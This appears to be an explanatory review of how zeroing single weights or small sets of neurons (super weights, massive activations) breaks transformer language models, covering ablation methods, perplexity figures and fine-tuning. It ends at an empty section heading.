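# Single points of failure in transformer language models: early components, fine-tuning and robustness

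## What it means for one component to break a language model

Llama-7B, an open language model that Meta released in 2023, answers ordinary prompts with sensible text. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of its roughly seven billion weights to zero, and the model then wrote gibberish.

A weight is a number that training adjusts and that then stays fixed while the model runs. Large networks usually keep working after losing many of their weights. Developers who want a smaller or faster model often prune it, which means setting its least useful weights to zero. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B, and its accuracy on English questions fell by only 1.1 percentage points. It is therefore surprising when the loss of a single weight breaks a model. Engineers call a component a single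 point of failure if its loss alone destroys coherent output. The component may be a weight, a neuron, an attention head or a layer. If several components have to fail together before the output collapses, they form a small critical set.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a network design from 2017 that Jurafsky and Martin explain in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and a final step converts the last token's vector into the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write text, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

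Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a weighted average of information from the current token and the tokens before it, and information passes between tokens only through these heads. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. In the Llama family and most similar models, this block has three weight matrices. The gate-projection and the up-projection each turn the token's vector into a longer one, typically three or four times as long. The block applies a smooth threshold function to the gate-projection's output and multiplies the result by the up-projection's output entry by entry, which gives one number per neuron. The down-projection then mixes these numbers back into a vector of the original length. Each entry of the down-projection therefore sets how strongly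 one neuron contributes to one coordinate of the token's vector, and the fatal weight in Llama-7B is one of these entries.

A block adds its output to the token's vector and leaves the old contents in place. This running vector is the residual stream. If h(i) is the vector that enters block i, and F is the block's computation, the update is

h(i+1) = h(i) + F(norm(h(i)))

The function norm rescales the vector to a standard length before the block reads it. The usual design, pre-norm, normalises the block's input but not its output, so a block can add a very large number to the stream.

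The stream after any block is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) points out that an extreme value from one block therefore persists unless a later block cancels it. An error persists in the same way. Suppose damage to block 4 shifts its output by e. Then h(5) is off by e. Block 5 receives the wrong vector, so its output is off by a further e′, and h(6) is off by e + e′. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, an error from the fourth block enters the input of 60 later blocks, while one from the 62nd enters the input of only two. Normalisation spreads the error across coordinates, because it divides them all by the same length, and attention heads carry it to later tokens.

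An error in an early component can affect many later blocks, but those blocks could also compensate for it. The equation alone does not determine whether early damage is worse than late damage.

The weights get their values in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines fine-tuning as taking that pre-trained model and adapting some or all of its weights to new data, such as instructions paired with good answers. Any dependence on a single weight that arose in pre-training is already there when fine-tuning begins.

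### Measuring the damage

Most of the studies measure damage by perplexity, where lower is better. For each token in a test text, the evaluator takes the probability p that the model gave that token based on the preceding ones, and computes −ln p. The average of these values is the log-loss, and perplexity is e raised to the log-loss.

Intact Llama-7B has a log-loss of about 1.74 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity is therefore e^1.74, or about 5.7, which means it is roughly as unsure at each step as someone choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. Removing the one weight raises the log-loss to about 7.1 and the perplexity to about 1,200. The typical probability of the right token drops from about 18 percent to less than a tenth of a percent. In their abstract, Yu and colleagues describe the rise in perplexity as three orders of magnitude, but the exact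 figures of 5.67 and 1,211 differ by a factor of 214, a little over two orders. The damaged model still retains some information about which words are likely, since a model that assigned all 32,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000.

Perplexity works well for comparing the same model before and after damage, but poorly for comparing different models, because it is an average per token and depends on how the software splits text into tokens. The measured size of a collapse can also change greatly with small differences in the test set-up. Two groups zeroed the same kind of internal value in Llama-2-7B and tested the model on WikiText. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported an infinite perplexity, while *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025)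 reported 8,977 with a slightly different set-up. The model had stopped working in both cases, so the difference between the two results means very little.

Many studies report multiple-choice accuracy, which can look respectable even when a model can no longer write coherent text, partly because guessing earns points. Removing one particular weight from Llama-7B cuts its accuracy from 73.5 to 0.5 percent on LAMBADA, where it must supply the last word of a passage without any options. On PIQA, which offers two options per question, accuracy falls only from 78.7 to 59.9 percent, and random guessing would score about 50.

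The measured damage also depends on the scoring method. In multiple-choice scoring, the evaluator takes the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer, so the right option only has to beat a few wrong ones. In free generation, the right token has to beat every other token in the vocabulary, which has 151,936 tokens in Qwen3-8B. Wen and colleagues followed questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in both formats before pruning. After pruning, the model still picked the right option but could no longer write the answer for 39 percent of these questions in Swahili and 12 percent in English. In such cases, the first token of the right answer had fallen to a median rank of 3.5. This is still close to the top, but greedy decoding gives a wrong answer because it always takes the top-ranked token.

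Errors also accumulate in free text because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, whereas a multiple-choice question ends after one step. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight feed-forward blocks from Mistral-7B. Its average on five multiple-choice tests fell from 69.3 to 64.3, and its average on five generation tests fell from 22.3 to 0.8. A Qwen model with eight feed-forward blocks removed answered a simple arithmetic problem with "first you and your a year and then the second or your".

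Retraining narrows this gap without closing it. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model and fine-tuned what remained. The model recovered nearly 90 percent of its original performance on classification tests and 63 percent on generative ones. Changes in ranking did not explain all of the loss, since removing certain middle layers made the model worse at sums even when it only had to produce the start of the answer. A good multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a damaged model still works, and results on perplexity or free-text generation deserve more weight where a study reports them.

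### What to put in place of the missing part

Ablation means deliberately disabling a component. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so the experimenter has to replace the output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on some other input.

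If a neuron's output is always between 7.5 and 8.5, mean ablation might set it to 8, resample ablation to perhaps 7.7, and zero ablation to 0. The later blocks learned to work with a value near 8, so a zero puts them in a state that never occurred in training. They may then produce nonsense even if the neuron carried almost no information about the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the more general objection that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

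*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two effects of replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make later blocks process the input as if it were a different one, or unlike any training input. To isolate deletion, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11 percent of the damage that zero did and 33 percent of the damage that the mean did, so by this measure nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the choice of zero.

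That ratio probably overstates the problem for newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama and Mistral, the two losses correlated at 0.988 or higher because the average activations were already close to zero. GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero, had the lowest correlation, 0.541.

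The choice between zero and the mean matters even less for weights. In a control experiment in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights with the overall mean of their matrix had almost the same effect on the output as replacing them with zero, because that mean is close to zero. Zero is an ordinary value for a weight, including the one in Llama-7B. The objection can still apply to activations, if removing the weight leaves one of them far from its usual value.

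The choice of replacement matters most for massive activations, a few very large and nearly constant values in the residual stream. When Owen and colleagues set them to zero in Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 5.13 to 8,977. When they set them to their mean, it stayed at 5.13. Mean and resample ablation remove the information that varies between inputs and keep whatever is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, so a component that only supplies a constant still supplies it after ablation. The unchanged perplexity therefore does not prove that these values are unimportant. Zeroing them does not break every model, however. It raised the perplexity of Microsoft's Phi-4 only from 6.08 to 6.23.

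The right replacement value depends on the claim being tested. Zero ablation can badly exaggerate how much a component contributes to a particular prediction, so the mean or a resampled value is a fairer test of that contribution. Zero is often the realistic choice for testing whether a model fails when it loses a part, because pruning sets that part to zero.

### Five questions about the evidence

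Accounts of fatal weights tend to conflate three claims: that single points of failure exist, that they sit early in the network, and that training cannot remove them. Testing these claims requires answering five separate questions.

Removing a single weight is enough to break Llama-7B. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, Yu and colleagues list six weights, but the list does not show that removing any one of them would break the model. Experiments that remove several components together can show only that a model depends on a small set of them.

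Yu and colleagues write that the super weight, their name for such an entry, is "always in an early layer", but their own directory includes entries in layer 10 of Llama-30B and layer 24 of OLMo-7B. Experiments are needed to determine whether those later entries are fatal on their own, and whether early damage looks worse merely because more blocks come after it.

To find out whether another architecture or training recipe would avoid this dependence on a single component, researchers would need to train new models, changing one ingredient at a time, and check both whether each model is still good and whether it still has a component whose failure breaks it. A survey of released models cannot answer the question, because most of them share the pre-norm design and were trained on the same next-token prediction task.

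Ordinary fine-tuning does not seem to move super weights. Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat as in the pre-trained versions of those models. Showing that the fine-tuned models depend on these weights as much as before would require a further experiment that ablates them before and after fine-tuning and compares the damage.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not push a model to stop depending on a single weight, because the model can give good answers on the new data as long as that weight is there. A fair test of whether fine-tuning can remove the dependence would penalise it directly, for instance by switching the component off at random during training so that the rest of the network has to work without it. The survival of a super weight through instruction tuning therefore does not show that such points of failure cannot be trained away.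 That claim needs a negative result from experiments that target the dependence.

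## Experiments that remove a single weight

Researchers knew before Llama that a few unusually large parameters can matter more than thousands of others. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, a 2018 Google language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. According to a summary by Yu and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Notre Dame, some outlier weights grow gradually from early in pre-training and cause spikes at a few fixed coordinates of the output vectors. Disabling these outliers markedly worsened both the training loss and the results on later tasks. Yu and colleagues went further and studied the effect of removing a single weight.

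### Finding the weight from one prompt

Zeroing each weight of Llama-7B in turn would take about seven billion test runs. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues record the inputs and outputs of every layer's down-projection while the model processes a single prompt.

Let X_ik be the output of neuron k for token i, and let W_jk be the down-projection weight that connects neuron k to coordinate j of the residual stream. The down-projection adds this sum to the coordinate:

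Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik W_jk

Llama-7B has about 11,000 neurons per layer, so the sum has about 11,000 terms. Most of them are small, and the positive and negative ones largely cancel. If one neuron's output and the weight attached to it are both far larger than the rest, their product dominates:

Y_ij ≈ X_ik W_jk

If each of the 11,000 ordinary terms has a size of about 0.01 and a random sign, their sum typically has a size of about 1. A neuron with an output of 200 and a weight of 2 adds 400, so the other terms hardly affect the total.

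The positions of the two spikes therefore give the coordinates of the weight. In Llama-7B, the input of the down-projection spikes only in layer 2 (the third layer, because the code counts from 0), at neuron 7003, and the output spikes in the same layer at coordinate 3968. The candidate is the weight in row 3968 and column 7003. When Yu and colleagues set it to zero, the massive activation shrank by 75 percent, which confirms that this weight produces most of it. Some models have several such weights, so the procedure is to remove one, run the prompt again and repeat until the largest activations have mostly gone.

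Yu and colleagues write that super weights always lie in a down-projection, but they monitored only down-projections in their search, so they could not have found one anywhere else.

Spikes identify which weights to test, but only removing a weight shows whether the model needs it. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) ran an adapted version of Apple's code, which flags a weight when both the input and the output value exceed 50. Every model in a set of mixture-of-experts models had candidates, but removing them broke only one model.

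A list of weights based on one prompt might also be misleading. To check this, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, ran 1,000 random passages from WikiText-2 through OLMo-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and noted which weights produced the largest spikes for each passage. Nine positions appeared for all 1,000 passages. The next most frequent appeared for 63 percent of them, and 58 different positions appeared at least once. The list stopped changing after about 100 passages. The strongest spikes therefore depend on the trained model and not on the prompt.

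The nine positions are in layers 1 to 12 of the model's 16 layers. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in layer 1, so at least seven positions spike on every input but are not on the published list. The consistency test did not involve removing them one by one, so they may be harmless, or the list may be incomplete.

### What Llama-7B loses

Removing the super weight raises Llama-7B's perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211 on WikiText-2 and from 7.08 to 764 on C4, a collection of web text. The model's mean accuracy over seven standard tests falls from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. That is still above the average for pure guessing, which Yu and colleagues put at around 30 percent, although they describe the result as a fall to guessing. The damaged model also does better than chance on some individual tests. It scores 39.6 percent on ARC-Easy, whose school science questions mostly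 have four options.

A control experiment kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, including some larger than the super weight. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only to 6.08, and mean accuracy fell only to 69.2 percent. Removing the super weight alone increased log-loss about 77 times as much as removing the other 7,000 together.

The control rules out size as the explanation. Llama-7B may still have other fatal weights, because the control and the search would both have missed a weight that is neither large nor the cause of a spike. Restoring the massive activation while the weight stays at zero recovers only part of the lost accuracy, so the activation does not explain the weight's full effect.

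Removing the weight shifts the model's predictions towards stopwords, the very common words that carry little meaning of their own. Yu and colleagues compared predictions before and after removal on 500 prompts from the last-word prediction test LAMBADA. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose about fivefold and that of a comma about tenfold, while words with more specific meanings became less likely. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns a probability of 81.4 percent to "cold", while the damaged model's top choice is "the", at 9.0 percent. Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B show the same shift.

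Yu and colleagues conclude that the super weight suppresses stopwords. A simpler explanation is that the increase in stopwords after its removal could be a symptom of almost any severe damage, because a model that can no longer use the context can do no better than predict common words and punctuation. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to damage the model equally badly in some other way and check whether stopwords increase as much.

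Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3. With the best factor, mean accuracy rose from 70.12 to 70.51 percent in Llama-7B and from 74.05 to 74.09 percent in Mistral-7B. They chose each factor by its average score on the same tests, which favours factors that scored well by chance, so gains this small are weak evidence that a larger super weight would improve a model.

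### Are super weights always early?

Yu and colleagues published a directory of 21 super weights in nine models. In this table, layer numbers again start from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Listed super weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 32 | one in layer 2 |
| Llama-13B | 40 | two in layer 2 |
| Llama-30B | 60 | two in layer 3, one in layer 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | one in layer 1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | one in layer 3 |
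| Mistral-7B | 32 | one in layer 1 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | two in layer 1 |
| OLMo-7B | 32 | one each in layers 1, 2, 7 and 24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | three in layer 2, three in layer 4 |

Eighteen of the 21 weights lie in layers 1 to 4, and every model has at least one in layers 1 to 3. The weight in layer 10 of Llama-30B is only a mild exception, because layer 10 is still in the first fifth of that model's 60 layers. The weight in layer 24 of OLMo-7B is clearly not early, since it is more than three quarters of the way through the network.

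The directory therefore contradicts the claim that super weights are always early. Yu and colleagues use "often" in a figure caption, and Apple uses "typically" in its summary of the work, which fits the list better than "always".

The directory alone does not show whether removing a late super weight does as much damage as removing an early one. Yu and colleagues tabulate the effect of removal on accuracy and perplexity only for Llama-7B, whose single entry is in layer 2. In OLMo-7B, all four listed weights write to coordinate 269 of the residual stream, so the weight in layer 24 acts on a coordinate that already holds a very large value from earlier layers.

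Removing that value may even help. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues found that late blocks in the Llama and Qwen models they studied cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. A search based only on spike size would flag a weight that cancels the activations as readily as one that creates them. Zeroing the layer 24 weight while leaving the other three intact would show whether OLMo-7B depends on it.

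### Repeating the removal in other models

Subramanian and colleagues at Amazon Web Services mainly tested whether fine-tuning only the super weights works, but they first repeated the removal experiment in ten models. For five of them, they report using coordinates from Yu and colleagues. For the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights they found in the down-projections.

| Model | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
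|---|---|---|---|
| *Published coordinates* | | | |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |
| *Largest weights* | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3 → 82.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5 → 74.9 |
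| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3 → 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8 → 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9 → 85.8 |

All five models in the upper half collapsed. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but it still answered 60.5 percent of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, so its score on this multiple-choice test reflected little of the damage.

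It is not entirely clear how Subramanian and colleagues chose the weights. They credit the OLMo coordinates to Yu and colleagues in their results table, but in their methods section they describe choosing the OLMo weights by magnitude. They also credit Yu and colleagues with three coordinates for Llama-3-8B, which is not in the published directory. These discrepancies can't account for collapses this large, but they make it harder to tell which weights caused them.

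Only the Mistral-7B result comes from removing a single weight. The other results show that a model depends on a critical set of at most two, three or six weights. In OLMo-7B, removing two weights is enough, although the directory lists four.

The forum post *Superweight surgery* also describes a one-weight test of OLMo-1B. The experimenter zeroed only one of the two listed weights, in row 1764 and column 1710 of layer 1. Perplexity on a portion of WikiText-2 rose from 17.4 to 2,884. Asked to complete "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the model wrote "the ocean" and then repeated itself. This is an informal experiment on one model, but it shows that removing one of the two weights is enough to disrupt that model, which zeroing both together could not show.

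The same experimenter then trained a correction to row 1764, keeping the rest of the model fixed. After 400 training steps, perplexity was back down to 25.2. The correction spread the repair over many entries of the row instead of simply restoring the missing weight, and keeping only its 16 largest entries made the result considerably worse. The weight's function could therefore be replaced, but only with further training.

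Removing one specific weight destroyed normal output in Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-1B. In all three models, the weight is in layer 1 or layer 2. This supports the claim that such weights tend to be in early layers, but these three were not chosen as a fair sample of early and late candidates.

The sizes of the collapses can't be compared across the three studies, because even intact OLMo-1B has a WikiText-2 perplexity of 10.1 in Yu and colleagues' set-up, 13.1 in Subramanian and colleagues' and 17.4 in the forum post.

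### Why the five null results prove little

Subramanian and colleagues state in their abstract that the damage from pruning super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs". The lower half of the table does not support so broad a claim, because the weights there were selected by magnitude alone, whereas Yu and colleagues look for a large weight attached to a very active neuron.

The difference follows from the product X_ik W_jk. If a neuron is nearly inactive, X_ik is close to zero, so removing even a very large weight changes almost nothing. Size had already proved a poor guide in Llama-7B, where the super weight is not the largest weight and removing thousands of other large weights did little harm. A search by magnitude could easily have produced a null result there too.

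Subramanian and colleagues' own measurements also support this. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach 1.20, against 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet removing the Qwen weights had no effect. In their appendix they rightly narrow the conclusion, writing that the phenomenon does not extend to all modern models "via magnitude-based identification".

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, also found that size alone is a weak guide to a weight's importance. They masked thousands of weights in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. Masking weights chosen by size did much less harm than masking weights chosen by size multiplied by gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the weight.

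Some researchers now call any isolated, unusually large weight a "super weight", which can add to the confusion. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) uses the term this way for the Pythia, OLMo and Qwen families. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, such a weight stands out by training step 5,000, when its size is about 1.0, and reaches 1.2 by step 143,000. This resembles the early growth of outliers that Kovaleva and colleagues saw in BERT, but it does not show that Pythia-70m would fail without the weight.

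### Spikes in newer dense models

A proper test of the five models would search for activation spikes and then zero the weights behind them. In the closest published work, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of massive activations in six dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but did not remove any weights.

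The researchers fed each model short sequences of random tokens and looked for the step-up block, the early block that first writes massive activations into the residual stream. They counted a feed-forward block as the step-up block if its largest output value exceeded 100 and was more than ten times the median. They then compared the block's inputs for the first token, which develops the massive activation, and the second, which does not. In each model, one input coordinate differs far more between the two tokens than the others do. In Llama-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, with a value of about 8.8 for the first token, while all the other coordinates stay below 2.

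This moderate input can produce a huge output because of the way the block multiplies. If x is the value at the special coordinate, the outputs of the gate-projection and the up-projection both grow in proportion to x. The block multiplies them together, so a neuron's output grows with x². For large x, the output of the whole block approaches

y ≈ x² Σ_j α_j ω_j

Here ω_j is neuron j's column of down-projection weights, rescaled to length 1. The number α_j is the column's original length multiplied by the neuron's gate and up weights for the special coordinate, or zero if the gate stays closed. Mao and colleagues can therefore calculate from the weights alone which neurons drive the spike.

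In Llama-3.2-1B, a single neuron, number 1417 in layer 1, accounts for 99.98 percent of the sum of the squared α values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, three neurons in layer 1 together dominate the sum. Subramanian and colleagues reported no effect for either model, although they tested the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model. Mao and colleagues found the same kind of structure in a DeepSeek model built on Llama-3.1-8B, which is also the basis of another model with a null result. At least some of the models where a search by magnitude found nothing therefore have the mechanism that produces super weights in older models.

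The method also passes a check against Yu and colleagues' directory. For Llama-2-7B, it picks out two neurons in layer 1, and one of them is number 7890, the neuron listed in the directory. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified the same neuron in a different way, from its exceptionally large gate and up weights. They traced its output to coordinate 2533, which is the other number in the directory's entry for that model.

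The step-up block comes later in some newer models. Among Mao and colleagues' six models, it is in layer 1 or 2 in five, and in layer 4 of 64 in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Sun and colleagues place it in the seventh layer of both Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and Qwen3-14B, which has 40. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive activations also begin at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. A search confined to the first three or four layers of these Qwen3 models would miss where the spike begins.

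None of this shows that the newer models have a single weight whose removal would ruin them. Phi-4 also has massive activations, but its perplexity barely changed when Owen and colleagues set them to zero. In five of the six models Mao and colleagues studied, two or three neurons write to the same few coordinates, so the other neurons might sustain much of the spike if one weight were removed. Llama-2-7B has the same arrangement, but the directory lists only one super weight for it.

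Llama-3.2-1B offers the cleanest test because one neuron accounts for nearly all of the effect. An experimenter could zero the largest entry in column 1417 of the layer-1 down-projection and measure perplexity again. The null result from Subramanian and colleagues already settles the question only if that entry was one of the two weights they removed.

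## Experiments that remove a few neurons, experts or scattered parameters

Removing components one at a time can miss a group that the model depends on. If four components do the same job and any one of them is enough, the model fails only when all four are removed. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for small critical sets of this kind in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They report finding one in every model, with between 3 and 45 members.

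### What counts as a neuron

In a feed-forward block, "neuron" usually means one of the inputs to the down-projection. Qin and colleagues use the word for any single output value of any component, and label it by layer and index. Most of the critical neurons they found are outputs of a down-projection. Each is a sum Σ_k X_ik W_jk, the amount that one feed-forward block adds to one coordinate of the residual stream.

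Masking such a neuron sets this sum to zero for every token, which has the same effect as zeroing a full row of the down-projection matrix. A row holds 8,192 weights in Llama-3.2-1B, so masking three or four of these neurons is a much bigger intervention than removing a super weight, although it still affects only a tiny part of the network.

Qin and colleagues write that their largest model has over 1.1 billion neurons, but they do not explain how they counted them. Their published rate implies about 62 million neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The three feed-forward projections in each layer have only about 295,000 outputs in total across that model's 16 layers, and the attention blocks add far too few to account for the rest. The fraction "three in 1.1 billion" therefore means little, but the count of three does not depend on the total.

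### Ranking neurons by noise

The search runs on a single 30-token passage from Wikipedia. Qin and colleagues add random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens, run the model, and record how far each neuron's value moves from its value on the clean passage. They repeat this 100 times and average the size of the change:

Imp(s) = (1/100) Σ_i |A_s(clean) − A_s(noisy input i)|

They then mask one more neuron at each step, starting from the top of this ranking, until the perplexity on the passage is at least ten times its original value. The masked neurons form the critical set. Finally, they test the damaged model on other text.

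The procedure takes little compute, but it may not find the smallest possible set. If only the neurons ranked 1, 2 and 7 matter, the search returns all seven. The score also favours neurons with large values, because it measures the absolute change. A neuron that falls from 300 to 250 scores 50, while one that flips from 1 to −1 scores 2.

The choice of passage hardly affects the search result. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the search found three critical neurons with each of sixteen passages in five languages. It became unstable only with texts shorter than about ten tokens, finding 10 to 39 neurons for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead of the usual seven.

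### How far the 21 models differ

These nine models cover the range of results on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 → 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.2 → 1,760,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 → 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.7 → 1,580,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 → 3,860,000 |
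| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 | 12.4 → 401 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.24 → 95,100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 → 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 → 101 |

Twelve of the 21 models failed after five or fewer neurons were removed, and six failed only after more than ten were removed. Model size does not predict the number, since the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models both failed after three.

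Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B and by a little over three in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, although the abstract by Qin and colleagues attributes the larger figure to a 72-billion-parameter model. A perplexity above the size of the vocabulary, which is a few hundred thousand tokens at most, means that the model assigns high probability to wrong tokens. Output can be just as unreadable when the model does not do this, so Gemma-7B's higher perplexity does not mean that its text is worse.

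The log-loss of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 2.0 to 4.6, which is serious damage but much less than in the other models. When Qin and colleagues raised the threshold from a tenfold to a hundredfold increase, they found no critical set in this model, even among the top 1,000 neurons. The claim that every model has a critical set therefore depends on the threshold.

### Any one of four is enough

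In two models with four critical neurons each, Qin and colleagues masked every possible combination of the four.

| Neurons masked | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

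In the 1B model, masking any three of the four raises the log-loss by at most 0.33, while masking all four raises it by 11.4. None of the four is therefore a single point of failure, but together they form a small critical set. The set has no unnecessary members, because leaving any one unmasked prevents most of the increase.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a larger model with three critical neurons, shows the same sudden drop on a single question. When asked for the capital of France, it still ranked "Paris" first with one of these neurons masked (74 percent probability) and with two masked (46 percent). With all three masked, the probability fell to 0.0005 percent and "Paris" dropped to rank 30,698.

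The four neurons behave like backups for one another, since any one of them can keep the model working almost normally. This account is simpler and fits the results better than Qin and colleagues' suggestion that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. In such a circuit, masking one neuron would disable all four.

Only these two models went through the full test. In the other 19 models, some neurons may be on the list only because they ranked above one that mattered.

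### Size matters more than sign

Qin and colleagues also multiplied the critical neurons by various factors instead of zeroing them, in two models based on Llama 70B.

| Factor | Perplexity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Perplexity of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
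| 0 (masked) | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

They ran this test to confirm that complete masking does the most harm, and it does. In the other rows, halving the values hardly matters, and reversing their sign does far less damage than deleting them. This suggests that later blocks don't read detailed information about the text from these values. The model seems to depend much more on the values being large in magnitude than on their being correct.

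Massive activations would behave this way. Suppose one coordinate of a token's vector is 300 and the others together have a length of 10. Normalising the vector to length 1 shrinks the combined length of the others to about 0.03. Halving the large coordinate, or reversing its sign, still leaves that length below 0.07. Deleting the coordinate raises it to 1, thirty times the usual value, and every later block receives an input unlike anything in training. The same reasoning would explain the backups, because one remaining spike is enough to keep the other coordinates small. It does not explain why the collapse begins between factors of 0.5 and 0.3.

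Qin and colleagues reject the idea that their neurons are merely "scale outliers". They repeated the masking with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers and got almost identical results. This rules out rounding errors and overflow as the cause of the collapse, but not massive activations, because an activation of 300 is equally large at all three precisions.

As a further check, they report that masking changed the models' "RMSNorm values", which relate to the normalisation step, by an average of exactly zero across layers. But masking drastically changed the predictions, so it must also have changed the vectors inside the network. The average was exactly zero in all three models tested, which suggests that the check compared something masking cannot change, such as the stored weights of the normalisation layers.

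Qin and colleagues' comparison of ranking methods is a stronger objection to the massive-activation account. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, they masked up to 1,000 neurons in order of activation size, and perplexity rose only modestly. If the critical neurons were the ones with the largest activations, this ranking should have put them first. The strength of this objection depends on how the ranking averages activations over tokens, which they do not specify. Averaged over all tokens, a massive activation of 300 on one token in a thousand comes to only 0.3, so a neuron with a steady value of 1 would rank above it. A more direct test would be to check whether the critical neurons write to the coordinates that hold massive activations.

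### Late layers and scores of zero

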